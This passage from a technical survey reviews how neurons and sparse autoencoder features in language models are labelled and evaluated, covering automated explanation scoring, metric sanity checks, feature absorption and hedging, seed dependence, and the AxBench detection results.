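Researchers used to name neurons by reading examples themselves, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4. They ran a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these excerpts, with the neuron's activation on every token, and wrote a short label. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

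Correlation depends mostly on the largest activations. Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The label has missed one of the two tokens that activate the neuron, but the correlation is still 0.97.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a top-and-random score, calculated on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that activate the neuron strongly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues regarded a different test as the gold standard. That test replaces the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. It took too much compute to run widely, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation,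 which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported labels for all 307,200 neurons, and more than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions that GPT-4 could label well, and the average rose to 0.718. Some of that gain was expected because the search optimised the score, but it suggests that single neurons are not the easiest directions to label.

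These labels also describe only the inputs that activate a neuron and leave out its effects. OpenAI's example is a neuron active on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely next or might help to count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) tries to cover the effects too by having a language model write one label from the texts that activate a neuron and another from the continuations that the neuron makes more or less likely.

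### What the strongest examples leave out

The 20 strongest of 50,000 excerpts are the top 0.04%, and a neuron may respond to quite different things at lower activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found clear cases of this by starting from concepts. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept from at most k of a layer's MLP neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single most useful neuron. They applied it to more than 100 features in seven open-weight Pythia models.

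Probing for two-word phrases such as "prime factors" identified many neurons that separated a phrase almost perfectly from other uses of its two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one of them, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those examples would describe a German spelling pattern and omit nearly all the other phrases that activate the neuron.

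Summary statistics can hide the same problem. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the F1.

A neuron's label can also depend on which texts are used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of a set of units in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Across four collections of texts, each unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns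 on average.

Their explanation has two main parts. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along any one direction differ in kind between collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the top ten usually have something in common even if the direction means nothing. In a control that supports this, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for units, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. A pattern among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a unit is special.

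The "neurons" in this experiment were hidden dimensions of BERT's output, which has no privileged basis, so we should expect them to do no better than random directions. MLP neurons, which the experiment did not test, might do better. Researchers can easily run the same comparison with random directions on any kind of unit.

### How often automatic labels are wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a prediction of when its neuron activates, so precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label.

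"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" measured the precision of neuron labels by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, it searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the labels do carry information. Even so, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

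Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's scores. These scores were all above 0.8, which leaves little variation to correlate with. Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score, for example when the label is "2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". The score uses five excerpts with the strongest activations, which all contain "2000", and five random ones, so the error can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%.

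Some of the errors arise because the test was strict, counting any activation above zero as active although GPT-4 had seen only the strongest examples. The labels' vague wording is another difficulty. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" should cover pasta.

### Which scores can tell a good label from a bad one

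In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 18 metrics, most of them from earlier studies, into one framework. Each metric compares the neuron's activation on each input with whether the label fits that input. As in Huang and colleagues' test, the label is treated as a detector of the neuron's activation. Perhaps the most common check is to ask people whether the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly fit its label, and Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall.

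Suppose a neuron is active only on days of the week. A text of 10,000 tokens contains 70 days of the week, 10 of them Mondays, and 700 words about time, including those 70.

| Label | Tokens that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 10 | 100% | 14% | 0.25 | 99.4% | 0.57 |
| "Days of the week" | 70 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Words about time" | 700 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 93.7% | 0.97 |

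"Monday" scores as well as the correct label on precision, and "words about time" does so on recall. F1 is low for both, but accuracy is high for both because the neuron is inactive on 99.3% of the tokens. AUROC is nearly perfect for "words about time", although nine in ten of the tokens that fit this label do not activate the neuron. If we instead use the neuron's activation to predict whether a token fits the label, AUROC favours the narrower label, with 0.997 for "Monday" and 0.55 for "words about time".

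Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test removes a random half of the list of inputs that fit a correct label. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long. Both changes should lower a metric's score, and the metric passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

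| Metric | Missing labels test | Extra labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Only five metrics clearly passed: F1, correlation on a uniform sample, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

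Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a correct label applies to a share p of all inputs, and we double the number of inputs it marks by adding wrong ones. Accuracy falls by p, and AUROC falls by p/(2(1 − p)). If the concept appears in one input in 2,000, both drops are smaller than 0.001. However rare the concept is, precision still falls by half and F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. This matters especially for SAE features, because training pushes them to be active only rarely.

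Top-and-random sampling makes an otherwise good metric unreliable, because half the sample consists of strong activations, which an overly broad label will fit. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why labels that scored well under Bills and colleagues' method did badly in Huang and colleagues' test.

A good metric must pass both checks, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested the metrics on units with a known function, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on a top-and-random sample scored 0.66.

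### What has replaced the 2023 procedure

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes explaining then simulating as the "classical" pipeline. Most of the newer work applies it to SAE features and tries to make it cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five cheaper ways to score labels, including one that judges a feature by the effects of intervening on it. EleutherAI estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to label MLP neurons and released a label for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

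Current procedures also sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten of the examples that activate the feature most strongly and five from each quarter of its activation range. A different model then tests the label, partly on hard negatives, which are texts where a similar feature is active but the one under study is not.

High scores can still have little to do with the label. In one common test, a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored runs of this test for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 Small. In 91% of the activating examples, the strongest token was exactly in the middle of the excerpt. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of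 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. When Chen cut excerpts at random positions, scores based on the labels had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels. The labels do help, but much less than the original scores suggested.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices made in building the pipeline account for most of the variation in label scores, and that the choice of corpus determines which features researchers can score.

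*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) labels polysemantic neurons by having a language model list everything that seems to activate a neuron, group the items by meaning, and write a label for each group. It then revises each label several times, checking it against the neuron's real activations. It found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The revisions raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The number of groups depends on how finely the system splits and merges meanings, so it is only a rough guide to how many concepts a neuron responds to.

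### Choosing and labelling neurons by contrast

If the labelling model receives only texts that activate a neuron, anything else those texts have in common can end up in the label. One remedy is to also give it similar inputs that do not activate the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models. Its example is a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, the method finds the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average. A vision-language model then describes what appears only in the strongly activating images.

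They also use the contrast to choose among candidate labels. A separate model turns images and labels into vectors, and they pick the label whose vector is closest to those of the neuron's images. As a simplified example, suppose "carton" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1). A picture of a cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to "cat". The contrasting picture, a cat without a carton, is (0, 1). Subtracting half of the overlap between the two pictures from the first one gives (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to "carton". If the vectors for "carton" and "cat" overlapped, subtracting too much would also remove part of "carton".

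Bouanani and colleagues report that contrast made labels more specific and more faithful, but two of their three metrics use images generated from the label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests are biased towards labels that are too narrow, so the third metric, a correlation on real images, is better evidence.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) applies contrast to text too, with a labelling prompt that asks for a feature that is "present in the positive samples but absent in the negative samples".

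Contrast can also help to decide which neurons to inspect. The simplest approach is to compute the difference in means over a layer's MLP neurons and look for the largest entries. Gurnee and colleagues use this to shortlist neurons before they train a probe. In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, they found one that responds to French text. Setting it to zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing a single neuron raised the error on French by only 0.2%.

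Sparse probing uses a neuron to detect a concept, and the neuron's errors help refine its label. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than the concept, while high precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text.

A neuron's activation can differ greatly between two prompts even if the output does not depend on that neuron, so attribution methods multiply the difference by the neuron's estimated effect on the output per unit of activation. Arora and colleagues do this with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measure the effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is". If a neuron's activation differs by 4 and each unit changes the preference by 0.01, its score is 0.04. A neuron whose activation differs by 0.5 but changes the preference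 by 0.6 per unit scores 0.3.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, contrast answers instead of prompts. On a multiple-choice question, a neuron may raise the probability of every option, which makes the correct answer more likely without helping the model choose it. They therefore score each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones, and add up the scores over three orderings of the options. They discard neurons that help on some questions and hurt on others. They identified "good" and "bad" neurons for four language tasks in LLaMA 2 and Baichuan 2, using only five example questions per task. The method does not produce labels. A neuron may help with sentiment questions because it responds to emotional words or because it responds to the format of the questions, and the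 score does not distinguish the two.

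## How a sparse autoencoder gives features, and how one is matched to a concept

Neuron inspection uses a model's own units, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features depend on how it is trained. Researchers still have to find the feature that represents a given concept, often among tens of thousands.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one entry for each feature:

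f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds one feature's encoder weights, and b_enc holds an offset for each feature. In the simplest version, σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower

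loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens. The first part is the reconstruction error. S(f) grows as more features are active, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for fewer of them.

The earlier example with sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8) shows how this works. Feature activations cannot be negative, so negative sentiment needs its own feature, with the decoder direction (−1, 0). That makes three features in two dimensions. A text with 2 units of positive sentiment and 1 unit of formality has the activation vector (2.6, 0.8). All offsets are zero.

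| Feature | Encoder weights | Weights · x | Activation | Contribution to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Negative sentiment | (−1, 0.75) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Formality | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The contributions of the two active features add up to (2.6, 0.8), which is exactly the original vector. The positive-sentiment feature's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction because they subtract what formality adds along the sentiment axis. They point the same way as the logistic probe in the earlier example. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies Haufe's argument about classifier weights to sparse autoencoders, treating the encoder as the detector and the decoder direction as the representation.

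Reconstruction error alone is not enough to identify this solution. Activations of 3 for positive sentiment, 1 for negative sentiment and 1 for formality also rebuild (2.6, 0.8) exactly, although they describe the text as both positive and negative. The sparsity term rules out this second solution because its activations sum to 5 (the L1 penalty), compared with 3 for the first, and it has 3 active features (L0), compared with 2.

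### What the main variants change

The first SAEs combined ReLU with the L1 penalty, which makes them underestimate activations. If a single feature has true strength s, the loss (s − a)² + λa is lowest at a = s − λ/2, so every activation is too low by the same amount. Raising λ to remove weak, spurious activations also shrinks the strong ones.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its training loss usually penalises L0 directly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, note that TopK and JumpReLU make it easier to separate whether a feature is active from how strongly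 it is active.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss instead. The dictionary contains nested smaller dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own features. Researchers can combine this loss with BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

All of these designs reward sparse, accurate reconstruction, which is only a proxy for finding meaningful features. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for each vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature and explain nothing.

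### Choosing the feature that stands for a concept

Training an SAE does not identify which feature, if any, represents the Golden Gate Bridge, so someone has to choose one. A test of an SAE on a concept therefore also tests how the feature was chosen. If the choice uses labelled examples, the SAE no longer has the advantage of needing no labels, and a fair comparison should give the other methods the same examples.

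The easiest way to match a feature to a concept is to search existing automatic labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts labels for many open SAEs, and Wu and colleagues relied on them in AxBench. The errors in automatic labels described earlier can lead a researcher to choose the wrong feature. The method also works only for SAEs that already have labels. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench used SAEs with relatively many active features per token because those were the ones with labels.

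Another way is to score every feature on labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues compare each feature's mean activation on texts with and without the concept, which is a difference in means over SAE features, keeping only the most relevant features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) trained a logistic probe for each first letter of a word and chose the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. For every letter, one or two features stood out.

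Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the users' own tags as labels. A feature counts as detecting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They score each pair of feature and tag by F1, corrected for how common the tag is. The corrected score is the F1 that the feature would have if the concept appeared in a fixed share π₀ of texts:

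F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (2 × recall + (1 − π₀)/π₀ × false-alarm rate + miss rate)

The assumed share π₀ can determine which feature scores higher. Suppose one feature has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, like the detector in the earlier base-rate table, and another has 30% recall and a 0.01% false-alarm rate. With π₀ = 0.5, the first scores 0.92 and the second 0.46. With π₀ = 0.001, the value Jørgensen and Hansen chose after tuning, the first scores 0.03 and the second 0.43.

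Searching so many features also turns up some that match the concept by chance. Suppose a researcher has 20 labelled texts, half of them with the concept, and 16,384 features that each fire at random on half of all texts. On average, about three of these features will agree with at least 18 of the 20 labels. Real features fire far less often, so the number would differ, but a researcher should still score the chosen feature on texts that weren't used to choose it.

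For steering, researchers can choose features by their effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses the logit lens to list the tokens that a feature should make more likely, then gives the feature an output score for how well its actual effects match that list. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, filtering out features with low output scores improved steering more than filtering out random sets of the same size. A high score shows that a feature acts predictably, but the researcher still has to decide from the tokens which concept it represents.

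*Look Before You Steer* (2026) selects features in two steps. It ranks features by how much more often they are active on prompts about the task than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then sets each feature to a fixed value and discards those that barely change the next-token probabilities. The second step measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a feature that only garbles the output would pass.

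The feature that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not optimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so adding related features that the ranking leaves out may improve steering.

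### Splitting and composition

Related features exist partly because a concept that has one feature in a small SAE can split into several in a larger one. In a 16,384-feature SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They count a feature as split when adding another feature to a sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. A researcher who picks only the lowercase feature gets good precision for "starts with L" but misses tokens that start with the capital. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because the parts are easy to recognise and a researcher can combine them.

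Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries bring researchers closer to a complete list of basic features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if the feature duplicated something already there. When the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's features were new, and the rest represented similar information more sparsely.

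Some of the duplicates were combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can lower its penalty by using nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The "blue square" feature then has perfect precision as a detector of blue, but if the shapes are equally common it finds only a third of the blue objects. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

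### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a narrow concept always comes with a general one, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Suppose "short" lies along (0, 1) and "starts with S" along (1, 0), so that the token "short" is at (1, 1). An SAE with one feature along each direction needs both to reconstruct the token, with an L1 penalty of 2. If the decoder direction of the "short" feature instead points along (1, 1), that feature can reconstruct the token alone, with a penalty of only 1.41. The "starts with S" feature can then be inactive on "short" without making the reconstruction less accurate. It still looks like a feature for words that start with S, but it misses "short".

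Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE developed this kind of hole but still recovered the two independent features.

They then found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter when the model was asked to spell the word. This effect was no longer significant after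 they removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe, which is good evidence that the "short" feature had taken over the letter information.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. The absorption measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

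Absorption mainly lowers a detector's recall. It also harms interventions. Suppressing the "starts with S" feature leaves that information in place for "short", and amplifying the "short" feature also adds "starts with S".

### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes another fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts together. In one example, the SAE has a single feature. A general concept, along (1, 0), appears alone in 30% of inputs and with a narrower concept, along (0, 1), in another 10%. A feature that points along the general concept leaves an average squared error of 0.10. The error is lowest, about 0.07, when the feature points along (0.96, 0.29), so training favours a direction that contains some of the narrower concept. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because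 the feature is active on the same inputs either way. If the two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature picks up a negative amount of the second one.

To measure this in language models, they added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present with 65,536. In a smaller experiment, they added a single feature, which came to respond to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

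Hedging affects both the encoder and the decoder, so it harms both detection and steering. It probably affects most SAEs trained on language models, since even very large dictionaries appear to miss some features and most concepts are correlated with others. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

### Dependence on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% shared features for Llama 3 8B depends on how they define "shared". They pair the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature is shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

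Some of these unshared features look good. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Another run had no close counterpart. A researcher who looked for that concept in the second run's SAE could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This does not conflict with the Llama result, because they used a smaller model and dictionary and compared only decoder directions. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. The stable features also mattered more for reconstruction. Their higher frequency does not explain this, because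 they still mattered more when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one.

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned more consistent features across random seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Larger dictionaries made the features less consistent, and longer training made them more consistent.

### Repairs and newer releases

Matryoshka SAEs are the most developed remedy for absorption. If a small inner dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short", the letter feature has to be active on "short", or the inner reconstruction will lack the letter information. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B by comparing a Matryoshka SAE, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features, to a BatchTopK SAE. Both averaged 40 active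 features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs and confirmed the advantage of the Matryoshka design at the sparsity levels researchers normally use. As dictionary size grew, absorption became only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs, but worsened more in the other designs. With more than 200 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others.

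The inner dictionaries are small, however, so hedging affects them more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observe that hedging adds some of the narrower concept to a general feature's encoder weights and absorption subtracts it, so the right balance could cancel the two out. They gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, multiplying the weight by a constant at each step inwards. In Gemma 2 2B, a constant of about 0.75 gave better results than a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on splitting, on detection with a few features and on one of two tests of how well an SAE isolates concepts. Higher constants did better on the other isolation test, and they could not fully explain why. They do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

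Nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. Gerasimov and colleagues address this by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new SAE from the features that recur most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

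Researchers can now try some of these remedies without training their own SAEs. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of both the base and chat models. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features, but the largest are available only for the residual stream at four layers of each model.

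The release also includes SAEs trained from extra random seeds for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity at those four layers. In the original Gemma Scope, every SAE started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team. McDougall and colleagues still list splitting among the open problems and ask whether Matryoshka training resolves it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has made basic SAE research a lower priority, so further fixes may have to come from other groups.

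## Detection tests on labelled text

A direction or feature that represents a concept should at least separate texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. To test this, researchers need only labelled texts and each method's scores for them.

### The AxBench texts

Wu and colleagues took the concepts for AxBench from the automatic labels of SAE features in Gemma Scope. A typical label is "References to rental services and associated equipment". They sampled 500 concepts for each of four places in the residual stream: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models.

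Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. Gemma wrote the negative texts by answering instructions normally. All concepts share one pool of negative texts, which helps keep the cost below one cent per concept.

The test set has about 72 texts per concept. Unlike the training set, it includes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. GPT-4o-mini listed the related words, looked for their other meanings and wrote the texts.

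Each method scores every token, and Wu and colleagues combine the token scores into one score for the text. In one passage they say they take the maximum, and in another the mean. The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
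| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to rate each text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled data | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| First principal component of differences | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

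The difference between the top two methods is not statistically significant. The principal component does badly partly because Wu and colleagues pair activations at random. About half the pairs therefore come from the same class, and the differences within those pairs contain nothing systematic about the concept.

### Choosing the feature, and counting words

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs and differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. For the bottom row, they used the feature whose label supplied the concept. If that label is wrong, GPT-4o-mini writes texts about something the feature does not respond to, and the feature scores badly even if it detects something else perfectly. The 0.695 therefore depends as much on the accuracy of the labels as on how well the features detect concepts.

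The better SAE row uses the feature with the best AUROC, based on each feature's highest activation on each of the 144 training texts. This raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference in means. So most of the SAEs' apparent weakness at detection came from picking the wrong feature. The difference in means still did better at all four places. The SAEs for the smaller model were also at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on the base model, not the instruction-tuned one.

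A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs and applies logistic regression to the counts. It doesn't use Gemma's activations, yet it scores 0.914, almost as high as the best SAE feature's 0.917. One reason is that many of the concepts are directly reflected in the words of the text. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

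Another reason is a confound in the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive texts and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so a classifier can do well by learning the two models' writing habits. Wu and colleagues say that the bag of words exploits such statistical biases. The hard negatives limit this shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. Suppose half the negative test texts are hard and a detector picks up only GPT-4o-mini's style. It would rank every positive text above every ordinary negative and do no better than chance against the hard ones, so its AUROC would be 0.75 even though it doesn't detect the concept.

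The topic of the instructions is a similar clue. For a concept about programming, GPT-4o-mini answered only programming instructions, whereas about 85% of the ordinary negatives are responses to instructions on other topics.

These confounds also affect the difference in means, and they can affect an SAE feature chosen on the same data. Only the feature chosen by its label avoids them. It is therefore more informative to compare each method in the table with the bag of words than with 0.5. The bag of words ranks a random negative above a random positive 8.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the difference in means, so the activations help, but much less than a score of 0.942 suggests.

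### Detection when the concept is rare

AUROC does not depend on how common a concept is, so Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. They added 3,600 negative texts for each concept and calculated the maximum F1 across thresholds. The methods ranked in much the same order as on balanced data, though the principal-component methods got much worse. SAE features still did poorly, although their rare activation might be expected to help on this test.

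This supports the ranking from the balanced test, but it is a lenient test of precision. It uses the best possible threshold for each method, whereas someone monitoring real text has to set the threshold in advance. Many concepts, such as Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' data, are also much rarer than 1%.

### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

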